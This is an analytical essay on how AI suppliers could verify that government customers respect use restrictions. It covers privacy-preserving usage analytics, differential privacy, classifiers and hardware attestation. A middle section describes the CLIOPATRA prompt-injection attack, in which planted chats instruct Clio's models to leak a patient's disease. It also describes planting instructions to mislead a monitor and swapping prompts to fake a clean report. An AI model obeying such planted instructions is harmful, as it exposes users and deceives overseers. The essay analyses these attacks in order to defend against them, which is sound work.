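OpenAI's researchers had used fixed categories from the start. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. A tool called Privacy Filter removed personal details. Five classifiers, each a language model given written definitions of its labels, then recorded features such as the message's topic and whether it was for paid work. No researcher read the messages, but the team checked the classifiers against public conversations. The researchers found that nearly 80% of use was for practical guidance, seeking information or writing, and only 4.2% of messages concerned programming.

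For a smaller group of users, the researchers compared these labels with data on jobs and education in a data clean room, a secure system that runs only approved queries. The system returned results only for groups of at least 100 users, according to United Nations University.

Fixed labels suit a compliance report better than Clio's open-ended groups. A use restriction defines what the verifier is looking for, so the parties can agree on the labels in advance. A security officer can approve a list of 30 labels once, but someone would have to check thousands of newly written descriptions before each release. However, fixed labels miss any use that nobody anticipated when writing them. The customer's own inspectors could occasionally run a Clio-style search inside the network and suggest new labels.

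Leaving a small group out of a report may not hide its size. Anthropic's appendix gives the example of a report on 100 conversations that shows 70% with low frustration and 29% with medium frustration. The report omits the only other category, high frustration, because it is too small, but a reader can still work out that it contains one conversation.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy prevents this kind of subtraction by adding random noise to the published numbers. Let D be a set of conversations and D′ the same set with one conversation added or removed. A program M that uses randomness is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

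Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In other words, the program would have been almost as likely to publish the same thing if any one conversation had never happened. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets how close the two probabilities must be, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. An ε of 0.1 lets them differ by a factor of about 1.1, an ε of 1 by a factor of about 2.7, and an ε of 10 by a factor of about 22,000. The other parameter, δ (delta), is a small allowance, such as 1 in 100,000, for cases that break this limit, and it can be zero.

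Suppose 40 conversations in a month carried the label "translation", and the agency wants to publish this count with an ε of 1 and a δ of zero. The program draws a random whole number and adds it to 40. Zero is the most likely draw, and each step away from zero divides the probability by e^ε, or about 2.7. The program therefore draws zero 46% of the time and a number from −2 to 2 about 93% of the time.

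Suppose the true count is 40, and the software draws 2 and publishes 42. The chance of publishing 42 was 6.3%. Without one of the conversations, the true count would have been 39 and the chance would have been 2.3%. The first chance is 2.7 times the second, which is the limit. A reader who sees 42 therefore learns very little about whether any particular conversation took place.

With an ε of 0.1, the published count would be wrong by more than 10 about a third of the time. The noise does not grow with the count, so an error that would make a count of 40 nearly useless would hardly matter for a count of 40,000. The agency does have to add more noise to each answer as the number of questions grows, because if it published the same count a hundred times with fresh noise, a reader could average the answers and get close to the true count. The ε values of separate reports on the same conversations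 therefore add up, and the agency has to divide a fixed total among them.

### Urania

Noise is easy to add to a count, but Clio produces sentences, which Tamkin and colleagues thought made a formal privacy guarantee difficult. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a team at Google, shows how to give such a guarantee by letting the conversations influence the sentences only through noisy numbers.

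Urania groups conversations much as Clio does, but with a version of k-means that adds noise to the centre points. It then adds noise to the size of each group and skips groups whose noisy size falls below a threshold. It samples conversations from each remaining group, and a model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts how often each keyword occurs and adds five times as much noise to each count as a single count would need, because one conversation can change five counts. A model then writes a description of the group from the most frequent keywords alone. Because this model receives no conversations, it cannot reveal private details from them even if it fails to follow its instructions, whereas Clio's privacy depends largely on models following theirs.

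The guarantee made Urania considerably less accurate. Anthropic had not published Clio's code, so Liu and colleagues wrote a simplified version. They compared the two on a public set of chats, measuring how many of the simplified version's topics Urania also found. The total ε below is the sum of the values they used for the separate steps.

| Privacy setting | Total ε | Largest factor allowed (e^ε) | Topics that Urania also found |
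|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | unlimited | unlimited | 91% |
| Very low | 17 | 24 million | 72% |
| Low | 14 | 1.2 million | 46% |
| Medium | 8 | 3,000 | 27% |
| High | 5 | 150 | 8% |

Even the setting called "high" allows a factor of 150, and it loses almost all the topics. The number of groups also fell, from about 3,700 at the very low setting to 300 at the high one. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the loss to the clustering algorithm, so a better one might help. Language models comparing pairs of descriptions preferred Urania's 62% to 70% of the time, but the researchers suspected that people would be more likely than the models to notice the missing detail.

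One of the paper's examples would matter to an intelligence agency. A user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The simplified Clio filed this under "Russian Language Support and Communication", but Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", possibly because its keyword list did not include "Russian". A compliance report could partly avoid this problem, since the parties know what the restriction forbids and could add the relevant terms to the list.

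Urania's guarantee also protects only one conversation at a time. Someone with 500 conversations gets much weaker protection, because removing all of them would change the data far more than the guarantee assumes. For the same reason, Urania would not hide a surge of thousands of requests before an operation.

Google has since used Urania on real conversations in which people asked its Nano Banana model to create or edit images (*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, 2026). Other researchers are working on alternatives. *SHIP* (2026) compares a new method with five existing methods with strict guarantees, including Urania.

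### Do private facts survive?

Before publishing the results of its 2026 pilot, Anthropic asked privacy researchers at Imperial College London to attack them. The team had two weeks, $1,000 of Claude credit and a list of the risks that worried Anthropic. It could not identify any user, but it worked out that one group of conversations involved a popular open-source program, because its description had kept some of the program's distinctive wording.

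Anthropic considered this a minor problem and plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially. It also thought a private tool was very unlikely to show up this way, because many unrelated users would have to be using it. But inside an intelligence agency, hundreds of analysts may use the same secret tool, so a minimum group size would do little to keep the tool out of the report.

The Imperial team tried to extract information from finished descriptions. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) also let the attacker add conversations to the data. They ran their own copy of Clio on 1,000 public chats plus an invented chat about a patient. The attacker knew the patient's age, sex and one symptom, and wanted to learn the patient's disease.

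The attacker planted 49 copies of a chat containing the known details, one fewer than the minimum group size, so Clio would keep the group only if the patient's chat joined it. The copies also contained instructions for Clio's first model to keep the wording intact and for its second to include the medical history in its description.

This was repeated for 100 invented patients. When Clio ran on Claude models, the attacker named a disease for 17% of the patients and was right every time. With Alibaba's Qwen models, the attacker named one for 65% and was right in 98% of those cases. For comparison, a model that guessed every patient's disease from the known details alone was right 22% of the time. The attack was harder in larger samples. With 100,000 chats and five known symptoms, the attacker named a disease for only 2% of patients when Clio used Claude models, but was still always right.

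In a separate test, Clio's final privacy check passed all 163 descriptions that had revealed a disease and gave more than half of them the top rating. Its output noted that there were no names or places and classed age, sex and illness as general information. Each of these facts is fairly harmless alone, but together they can identify a person to someone who already knows part of the story. This makes the check's 98% score in Anthropic's own test much less reassuring.

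With Claude models and an ε of 25, the attacker's answers were right 48% of the time against Urania, compared with 100% against Clio. At an ε of 50, they were right 65% of the time against Urania. The formal guarantee means almost nothing at such high values, so the noise evidently gave more protection than the guarantee requires. Kairouz also co-wrote *Urania*, but the numbers for Clio do not depend on that comparison.

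Anthropic regards attacks of this kind as possible but impractical. An attacker would not know when the company would sample conversations or what it would ask, and the planted chats would have to get through random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that malicious actors already send Claude large numbers of conversations, and that wider access for outside researchers gives more people the motive and knowledge to try. Anthropic is probably right about a stranger attacking an occasional study, but its argument would be weaker for a monthly compliance report based on the same questions each time.

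An adversary with no account on a classified network could still plant instructions in the intercepted messages and captured documents that agencies feed to models. This would be difficult without knowing how the monitoring works, which gives the agency a reason not to want the prompts published. A unit with something to hide could also plant instructions to mislead the verifier. In one version of the attack, the planted text made Clio describe a group of conversations as requests for a paper about covid-19 and a disease. A similar instruction might get a surveillance project described as routine translation.

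### Common uses and rare violations

Anthropic and OpenAI built these systems to find out what people commonly do with a chatbot, but someone checking a use restriction may be looking for something that happened once. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as "a single example of extreme misuse", and that it cannot prove that something did not happen.

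When Anthropic looks for violations itself, its safety staff run Clio without the minimum group sizes or the final privacy check, and they can trace the results to individual accounts. They found a network of accounts producing spam for search engines this way, although no single conversation had broken the rules. Only a small number of authorised employees may see these results. The company apparently could not produce one report that both protected users enough and gave enough detail for enforcement.

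The minimum number of accounts is a particular problem for detecting mass surveillance. If an agency automated the work, one account might send a million requests a day. Clio would drop a group of these requests, however large, because they all came from one account. A threshold of 100 users would also hide a unit of 30 analysts, no matter how much they used the model. A compliance report should therefore base its thresholds on the number of conversations, at least for labels that describe forbidden uses.

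Differential privacy also makes small counts uninformative. Suppose an agency publishes a noisy count of forbidden conversations with an ε of 1. If the true count is zero, the published count will be one or more about 27% of the time. If the true count is one, the published count will be zero or below just as often. Better analysis of the report cannot fix this, because the method is designed to hide the difference that one conversation makes. The noisy count could clearly reveal a surveillance programme with 10,000 forbidden conversations, provided that the classifier recognised them, but it would not help detect an analyst who looks up a neighbour.

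This suggests two reports. One would stay inside the network, with no minimum sizes and links to accounts, so that the customer's own inspectors could find individual misuse. The other would go to the outside verifier and contain only noisy totals. The inside report would help little if the customer itself were hiding the forbidden use.

Every step that reads content could run inside a classified network. The customer would need a model to extract facets or assign labels, a small program to compute embeddings if it wanted open-ended groups, and some spare computing power. Annamalai and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single high-end graphics processor. The supplier would have to send in the software, the questions and occasional updates, which the customer would inspect before installing.

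The facets and embeddings should stay inside, since they preserve much of what the conversations were about. So should Clio's written descriptions, unless an officer reviews each one. A short table would have to leave, giving the noisy count for each agreed label, the total number of conversations and the period covered. The verifier would also need to know the value of ε, which version of the software and questions produced the table, and how often the classifier was wrong on test cases. The table alone would not prove that the customer ran the agreed software. Some designers propose protected hardware to address this problem.

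## Can the data tell a forbidden use from a permitted one?

Even if a customer honestly runs the agreed software on every request, the table it sends out could be misleading, because a classifier assigns the labels and will get some wrong. How much these errors matter depends on how rare the forbidden use is and on whether the text of a request contains the facts that make the use forbidden. A classifier can recognise instructions for building a bomb from their wording, but a list of phone numbers looks the same whether or not a judge has approved a search of them.

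### A classifier for nuclear risks

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier it had built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The NNSA knows which technical details would help someone make a nuclear weapon, but it could not share much of this with Anthropic because it is classified. Anthropic could not give the NNSA the conversations in which people might ask for such details, because it had to protect its users' data.

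According to Anthropic, NNSA staff first spent a year trying to get dangerous answers out of Claude in a secure environment. They then gave the company a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They kept the NNSA's secrets out of the list and wrote it at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to use it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and ran it on invented test prompts, so no real conversation left the company. It sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the scores against the correct labels. Anthropic adjusted the classifier after each round.

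In the test, the classifier flagged 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were right. But the test was small, with more than 300 prompts according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. These results imply that about 73% of the prompts concerned nuclear weapons, which leaves roughly 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations would still have about a 9% chance of flagging none of 80. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate was below 0.1%, Anthropic would have needed to test about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

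Anthropic then ran the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic, where it did raise false alarms. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second program, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from the company's own testers, who were trying to misuse Claude and did not know the classifier was running. Anthropic reported that the classifier worked well on real traffic but gave no error rates.

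A customer and a supplier could use the same method on a classified network. The customer would describe signs of a forbidden use in terms it could share, the supplier would build the classifier, and the customer would test it on real requests and send back only the error rates. This depends on the customer wanting the classifier to work. The NNSA did, and so would an agency worried about its own analysts. But an agency hiding a surveillance programme could leave out the signs that would help others detect it. To check such an agency, the verifier would need test cases from someone else, such as former inspectors or intelligence lawyers.

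The classifier would also need a different baseline for normal use. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) points out that a company can struggle to tell a legitimate nuclear researcher from someone who wants to build a bomb. Many people at the Pentagon, unlike most members of the public, have a good reason to ask detailed questions about warheads.

### Ten violations in ten million requests

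Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Let v be the share of requests that are forbidden, d the share of forbidden requests that the classifier flags, and a the share of permitted requests that it flags by mistake. The chance that a flagged request is really forbidden is then

P(forbidden | flagged) = d·v / (d·v + a·(1 − v))

Suppose an agency sends 10 million requests a month, 10 of which are forbidden. Suppose also that the classifier detects 90% of forbidden requests and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. These figures are invented, but that false-alarm rate is lower than the nuclear test could have demonstrated. The classifier would flag 9 of the 10 forbidden requests along with about 10,000 permitted ones, so only about one alarm in 1,100 would be real. At five minutes per alarm, checking a month's alarms would take more than 800 hours, which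 would occupy about five inspectors full time. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

A second check can greatly reduce the inspectors' work. Suppose a slower, more expensive model rereads every flagged request with more context, and passes on 90% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones. The inspectors then receive about 8 real alarms and 100 false ones, which they could read in little more than a day. This works only if the second model makes different mistakes from the first. Anthropic's second program could clear the conversations about the news because the other flagged conversations supplied the missing context. Rereading a request will not help if the missing fact is in a document the model cannot see, such as a court order in a lawyer's files.

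An outside verifier who receives only monthly totals could not detect the nine real alarms, because the number of false alarms would typically vary by about 100 from month to month by chance alone. A small change in the agency's work could also raise the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.11%, which would add 1,000 alarms. The total would hide scattered misuse even if the agency added no noise for privacy.

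### Counting alarms by account

Sustained misuse is much easier to find if the inspectors count alarms by account. If one account sends 50,000 forbidden requests in a month, the same classifier flags about 45,000 of them. An ordinary account with the same number of requests produces about 50 alarms. The inspectors could spot the difference without reading any requests. The agency's total would also jump from about 10,000 alarms to about 55,000, which an outsider could see too. Even if a far worse classifier detected only 20% of forbidden requests and wrongly flagged 5% of permitted ones, the misused account would still produce about 10,000 alarms and the ordinary one about 2,500.

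Counting alarms by account can help detect even the ten violations if one person commits them all. Suppose the 10 million requests come from 10,000 accounts, with 1,000 from each, so that an innocent account has one false alarm on average. If ten people each sent one forbidden request, each would have about two alarms, but about 2,600 innocent colleagues would have two or more. If one analyst sent all ten, perhaps while compiling a file on a neighbour, the account would have about ten alarms. It might well stand out, because the chance that any of the innocent accounts would reach nine is only about 1%.

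These calculations assume that false alarms are independent, but a classifier tends to make the same mistake on the same kind of material. A team that studies foreign nuclear programmes might trigger the nuclear classifier all day, and a team that translates intercepted foreign calls might look much like one that translates American calls. Counting alarms by account therefore finds teams whose work resembles the forbidden use. An inspector could examine each team once and mark its work as legitimate, which would shorten the next month's list, but someone would have to check from time to time that the team's work hadn't changed.

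The accounts also need to correspond to people or projects, and they may not if requests arrive through a platform such as Palantir's. A user can also split a forbidden task across several requests that each look harmless.

### Domestic surveillance

So far the examples have assumed that a classifier can recognise 90% of forbidden requests. This may be impossible for domestic surveillance, because the log often lacks relevant facts, such as whether the people concerned are US persons, how the agency acquired the data about them, and whether a court order or other legal authority covers the search. In American surveillance law, a US person is roughly a citizen or permanent resident, in the country or abroad, and the term also covers some American organisations.

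A request may contain hints about a person's nationality, such as an address in Ohio. But a phone number that begins with +1 may be Canadian, and an American in Beirut may have a Lebanese number. Even the agency may not know the person's nationality.

The log may contain slightly more about where the data came from. If an AI agent searches a database, its tool call normally includes the database's name, so an inspector could use the agency's own records to find out whether the contents came from a data broker, a foreign intercept or a warrant. An outsider might see only a table name that doesn't identify the source. If an analyst pastes the data in by hand, the log won't include even that name. An analyst also has no particular reason to mention the legal order to the model.

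Imagine that two analysts each upload 5,000 phone records and ask who called a certain number most often. One has a court order and the other does not, but their requests are otherwise identical. A classifier that flags one will flag the other. More generally, consider any set of possible log entries, and compare the chance that a forbidden request produces an entry in that set with the chance that a permitted request does. Let T be the largest difference between these chances that any set gives. T is 0 if forbidden and permitted requests look exactly alike, and 1 if they never look alike. For every classifier,

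d − a ≤ T

A classifier can therefore detect 90% of unlawful searches with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% only if T is at least 0.899. If T is close to zero, a classifier that flags 90% of the unlawful searches will also flag about 90% of the lawful ones, however good its model is.

The log contains better evidence about the scale of surveillance. It could show, for example, that the model wrote profiles of 40,000 people in a month, most of them with American home addresses. This would nearly prove a violation of Anthropic's red line, even if the government had bought the data legally. It would prove less under OpenAI's contract, which forbids domestic surveillance only if it is intentional. The agency might answer that it was looking for foreign agents and that the Americans' records happened to be in the same files.

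The language that OpenAI added in March also leaves out the word "mass". This makes it stricter, because it forbids tracking or monitoring even one US person, such as a journalist. But while a verifier can detect the surveillance of a whole city from the volume of requests, the surveillance of one journalist may be among the ten violations in ten million.

A customer could add the missing facts to the log by requiring users to enter them for every job that processes data about many people. Users would enter the source of the data, whether the people are thought to be Americans, and the reference number of the legal authority. Software could count the jobs with an empty field. A dishonest user could enter false information, but an auditor could compare a sample of entries with the legal files, and a false entry would itself be evidence of wrongdoing.

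### Autonomous weapons

OpenAI's contract refers to the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group, noted in 2023 that the directive does not specify what level is appropriate.

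The directive determines which weapons need an extra review, according to Lawfare, a publication on national-security law. It does not ban any weapons, though many people think it does. Three senior officials must approve a weapon that needs the review before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. Some autonomous weapons are exempt, including those that defend a base or a crewed ship against incoming missiles while an operator supervises. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons.

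This makes OpenAI's contract hard to check. The contract forbids the Pentagon from using the model to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. But the directive allows approved weapons to engage targets without further intervention, so it does not require a person to approve every attack. A verifier would first have to establish which weapon was involved and what the policy required for it. The reviews leave documents, and the Pentagon is also supposed to record why a weapon did not need a review. A cleared auditor could ask for these records, but they would not be in the model's log.

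Suppose a model receives descriptions of 40 vehicles from drone footage and returns a ranked list of ten targets. The log contains the list but not what happened next. An officer may have studied it for ten minutes or approved it at a glance, or other software may have sent it straight to a weapon. *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, cites a source who had spoken to The Verge and who criticized OpenAI's classifiers because they could not confirm that a person had reviewed the decision to attack. The source is anonymous, but the criticism seems right, because the classifiers examine the model's inputs and outputs, and the review takes place elsewhere.

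Sometimes the log alone would show that nobody reviewed the targets. If the model returned a list of targets and, within a second, issued a tool call that sent a drone to attack the first one, nobody could have considered the list in between. If an officer clicked "approve", the surrounding software could record the click, but that would not show that the officer had thought about the target.

Timing can provide stronger evidence. *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, a proposal drafted for Google, suggests looking at how many recommendations each reviewer handles and how much time is available for each decision. If a model produces 1,200 recommendations during an eight-hour shift and two officers review them, they have an average of at most 48 seconds for each. That may be enough for an empty ammunition truck in a desert, but it is probably too little for a house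 in a town. No real review could take place in two seconds, but a long average would not prove that the officers used the time well.

An engineer could learn some of this more directly by examining the software around the model. The design would show whether the target list goes to a screen with an approval button or straight to a weapon. OpenAI's cleared engineers could possibly do this if the Pentagon let them see the whole system. The directive requires weapons to use technology and data sources that relevant personnel can audit, so the Pentagon may already have records of who approved what. However, the directive does not entitle a supplier to see them.

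The policy may soon change. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and ordered a yearly review. The Pentagon did not appear to have published an update by early December. In July, Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) still described a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

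OpenAI says later changes in law or policy will not weaken its contract, because the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed. But in the passage the company published, the directive's date appears only in a sentence about testing. The clause about human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. If the new directive is looser and the two sides read this clause differently, they will disagree about what the classifier should flag.

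### Would the model have to be on the weapon?

OpenAI's main argument about autonomous weapons is that its cloud-only models could not power a fully autonomous weapon, which the company says would need a model on an edge device in the weapon. This argument does not depend on classifiers.

Speed and the risk of jamming are good reasons to run the software on board. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 28 metres a second, so a model that takes two seconds to answer cannot steer it through the last 50 metres of an attack. An enemy can also jam the connection. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the constant link to an operator as a critical weakness of today's drones. Most of them crash or drift off course without it. A weapon that must find its own targets after losing contact needs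 a model on board, and OpenAI's argument holds for weapons of this kind.

However, one computer can select the target and another can carry out the attack. Transformer gives the example of the Bumblebee, a drone used in Ukraine. After a person selects a target, the drone does the rest by itself, including the strike. If a model in a data centre selected the target instead, the whole system would select and engage targets without a person, even though the large model ran only in the cloud. A two-second delay would hardly matter if the model were choosing among 40 vehicles ten minutes before an attack.

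Some drones of the kind used in Ukraine already divide the work in a similar way. A small vision model on a cheap computer quickly classifies whether something is a target, and the rest of the processing happens in the cloud. Anthropic rejected the distinction between cloud and edge for roughly this reason, according to reporting in The Atlantic quoted by Transformer. The reporting calls the distinction "less a wall and more of a gradient".

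CSIS reaches a similar conclusion, although it wants the United States to adopt autonomous weapons faster. It argues that the updated directive should count the software that assigns targets to drones as a weapon system in its own right. It says people still apply the definition mainly to the drone or missile. A supplier that does the same could sincerely believe that its model has nothing to do with autonomous weapons while the model chooses their targets.

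The Pentagon may not have built such a system. CSIS says Maven, which became a formal Pentagon programme in March, was designed for intelligence and targeting and cannot yet coordinate thousands of drones in real time. Pentagon staff were using ChatGPT on Maven by September, but there is no public evidence that ChatGPT selects targets there.

The cloud-only rule is more useful for monitoring than for making autonomous weapons impossible. If the model runs in a data centre, every target list it produces passes through a server that can log it, and OpenAI's classifiers can examine it. If the model ran on a drone, the only log might be on the drone, which could be destroyed in the attack.

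### High-stakes decisions

OpenAI's third red line forbids high-stakes automated decisions and gives "social credit" systems, which score citizens on their behaviour, as an example. The contract only bars the model from taking over high-stakes decisions for which law, regulation or department policy requires a person's approval. If no such rule covers a high-stakes decision, the Pentagon could automate it without breaking the contract, even though doing so would cross the red line as OpenAI publicly describes it.

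Even when a person must approve the decision, the log will not show how much that person relied on the model. Suppose an office asks a model to assess 2,000 applicants for security clearances. The model recommends refusing 140, and an official refuses 139 of them. The recommendations are in the model's log and the refusals are in a personnel database, so an inspector would have to combine the two to see the pattern. That pattern could mean that the official signed whatever the model produced, or that the model was good and the official checked its work carefully.

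A better test would be to see what officials do when the model is wrong. The agency could occasionally replace a recommendation with a deliberately bad one, and have a second person correct the decision before it affected the applicant. If the officials approved 19 out of 20 bad recommendations, they would clearly be relying on the model. The military could do the same with target lists during exercises. Only the customer could run such a test, but it could report the result as a single percentage without revealing anything about a real applicant or target.

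A violation would be easiest to detect if the model carried out the decision itself. If an AI agent assesses an applicant and then issues a tool call that changes the applicant's status to "refused", the log contains the whole process. The verifier would only need to know whether a person must approve the change before the database makes it.

### Rules that a log can test

Arms-control negotiators faced a related problem with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, although the two had an identical first stage. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* explains that inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off, and argues that AI has no comparable physical signal. The article is mainly about predicting what a model will do. How people have used a model is easier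 to establish, because use leaves a log and the parties can base their rules on what the log contains.

Governments have mostly written other kinds of rules. The June memorandum forbids national-security agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. Whether or not that is fair, a verifier cannot apply the rule without knowing what the agency had authorised and how its lawyers interpreted the law. Several terms in OpenAI's contract raise the same difficulty. The contract requires a defined foreign intelligence purpose for handling private information, and allows domestic law-enforcement work where the Posse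 Comitatus Act, which limits the use of the military as police, and other laws permit it.

The table shows how much an inspector could learn about each restriction from a full log of content and metadata. An outsider who received only totals would learn less.

| Restriction | Visible in the log | What an inspector could infer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No domestic surveillance | Names, numbers and addresses; databases searched; profiles written | Whether the work covers many people, and whether most of them live in the United States | Citizenship, the origin of the data, any legal order, and the user's intent |
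| No autonomous weapons | Target lists, tool calls and times | Whether anyone had time to review each target, if the number of reviewers is known | Whether a person judged each attack, and what the weapon did |
| No automated high-stakes decisions | Scores, recommendations and changes that the model made itself | How often officials follow the model, if the agency adds their decisions | Whether officials relied on the model, and whether the law required their approval |
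| No use by certain agencies | The account behind each request | Whether an excluded agency uses the service directly | Whether another office passes on the answers |

The last restriction concerns who uses the model, not why, and a contract could treat surveillance in a similar way. The framework drafted for Google would forbid using AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people not already identified as subjects of an investigation. The bulk data and the profiles would both appear in the log. Software inside the network could compare the names in the profiles with the agency's list of subjects and report how many did not match. The verifier would not have to judge anyone's intentions, but it would need some assurance that the agency had not added everyone to the list.

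Rules of this kind can be crude. Suppose a contract forbids the customer to use a model to profile more than 1,000 people in a month without a court order for each person. An army that profiled 3,000 evacuees in a month to reunite them with their families would break the rule, but an agency that profiled 900 journalists would not. The parties could exempt humanitarian work, but deciding whether a job was humanitarian would again require knowing its purpose.

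Rules that depend only on observable acts are also difficult to negotiate, because they almost always forbid something lawful. The Pentagon broke with Anthropic rather than accept limits beyond the law. But it did agree that its intelligence agencies would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement, even though such use might be lawful. The Pentagon may therefore accept a simple limit when it can easily renegotiate the limit or use another supplier.

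A compromise would be to keep the legal rule and use the observable one only to decide which cases need a closer look. Profiling more than 1,000 people would then be allowed, but it would prompt an inspector inside the agency to ask for the legal authority. The agency could report the number of such jobs each month and how many had an authority on file. The June memorandum ordered a governance policy for AI in national-security systems, with reporting requirements that could cover these records. The inspector could approve evacuations quickly. But if the agency's lawyers had approved mass surveillance in a secret memorandum, the report would count it among the jobs with an authority on file.

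## How can an outsider know that the report was computed honestly?

A verifier who had the customer's log could check the table the customer sent by running the agreed software on the log and comparing the results. On a classified network the verifier does not get the log, so a customer that wanted to hide a surveillance programme could put false numbers in the table. The verifier therefore needs evidence that the agreed software produced the table, and that evidence must not contain the log. Some processors can sign a statement that the table came from the agreed software. Certain mathematical proofs could provide the same evidence without special hardware, but they would require much more computation.

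### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor, designed so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter its memory. The processor encrypts this memory, so even the operating system, which can normally read everything on a computer, can get only scrambled data from it. Intel and AMD make server processors that protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) this way. Nvidia's H100 graphics chip extends the protection to AI models running on it.

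The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement saying which program it is running. To identify the program, it uses a hash, a fixed-length string of digits computed from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the whole hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. A monthly compliance report could work like this:

1. The supplier writes the monitoring program, and the customer and the verifier both inspect the source code. Each builds the program from that code and computes its hash. The program fixes everything that could affect the result, including the classifier, the definitions of the labels and the amount of noise.
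2. The verifier sends the customer a long random number.
3. The customer loads the program into the protected environment, and the processor computes a hash of what it has loaded.
4. The program reads the month's log, labels each request and produces the table.
5. The processor signs a statement containing the program's hash, the verifier's random number, and hashes of the log and the table. It uses a key that the chip maker has certified.
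6. The customer's security officer reads the table and releases it with the signed statement. The log and the individual labels stay inside.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks for the recipient of such a statement. The signature must lead back to the chip maker's certificate, the program's hash must match the approved one, and the random number must be fresh, which shows that the customer is not reusing an old statement. Here the verifier would also check that the table matches its hash. If the customer had altered the classifier to ignore addresses in Ohio, the program's hash would no longer match the approved one.

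None of this needs a live connection. An officer could carry the random number into an air-gapped network on a sheet of paper and bring the table and the statement out on a disk.

The inspection in the first step matters because an attestation only identifies a program. If the program contains a hidden command that sets every count to zero, the processor will still sign its output. The customer has its own reason to inspect the program closely, since a careless one could leak the log it was supposed to protect. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, point out that a protected virtual machine can still use the network and write to disk unless its software prevents this.

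The hash also covers only what the processor loaded at the start. If the program later reads a classifier or a set of instructions from another file, the attestation does not cover that file unless the program hashes it too.

### Google's "provably private insights"

Google already uses this hardware to summarise private text. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) introduced the system, and *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. For example, Google uses the system with its Recorder app, which transcribes speech on people's phones, to find out what kinds of things people record without being able to read the transcripts.

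A phone encrypts a transcript before uploading it and attaches an access policy, which lists the programs that may process the transcript and the privacy settings they must use. A separate program, the key service, holds the decryption keys in its own trusted execution environment and releases a key only to programs that match the policy. One such program runs Gemma, a small Google language model, which reads each transcript and assigns it a topic. The software resets the model after every transcript so nothing carries over to the next. Another program adds up the topics and applies differential privacy, and Google's analysts see only the noisy totals.

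The phone uploads data only if a public log lists both the key service and the access policy. Google publishes the source code, so outsiders can rebuild the programs and check that their hashes match the log. This prevents Google from quietly giving one group of phones a weaker policy.

The key service also limits how many times Google may use each transcript, because repeated answers would gradually cancel out the noise. If Google restarted the key service to reset the counter, the restart would also destroy the keys and make the transcripts unreadable.

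The system runs in production on ordinary AMD server processors, using a version of Gemma with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Cheu and colleagues report what it does in production but do not measure the slowdown. They were adding support for Nvidia's chips so that the system could run models with more than 20 billion parameters.

An outsider can verify that only approved programs handled the transcripts and that Google added the promised noise, but not which question Google asked about the transcripts. Google supplies the prompt and the model's weights when the program runs, and the access policy omits both because the privacy guarantee holds whatever the prompt says.

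That choice makes sense for protecting phone users, but it would let an agency produce a misleading compliance report. The agency could replace "Does this request build a profile of an American?" with a question whose answer is almost always no, report a total near zero, and pass every check. The system would still be provably private. To prevent this substitution, a compliance system would have to add the hashes of the prompt and the weights to the policy, which seems a fairly small change.

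### A log that shows tampering

An attestation can show that the program read a certain log, but not that the log has stayed unchanged since the requests arrived. A customer could edit January's entries in February and then run the program honestly on the edited log.

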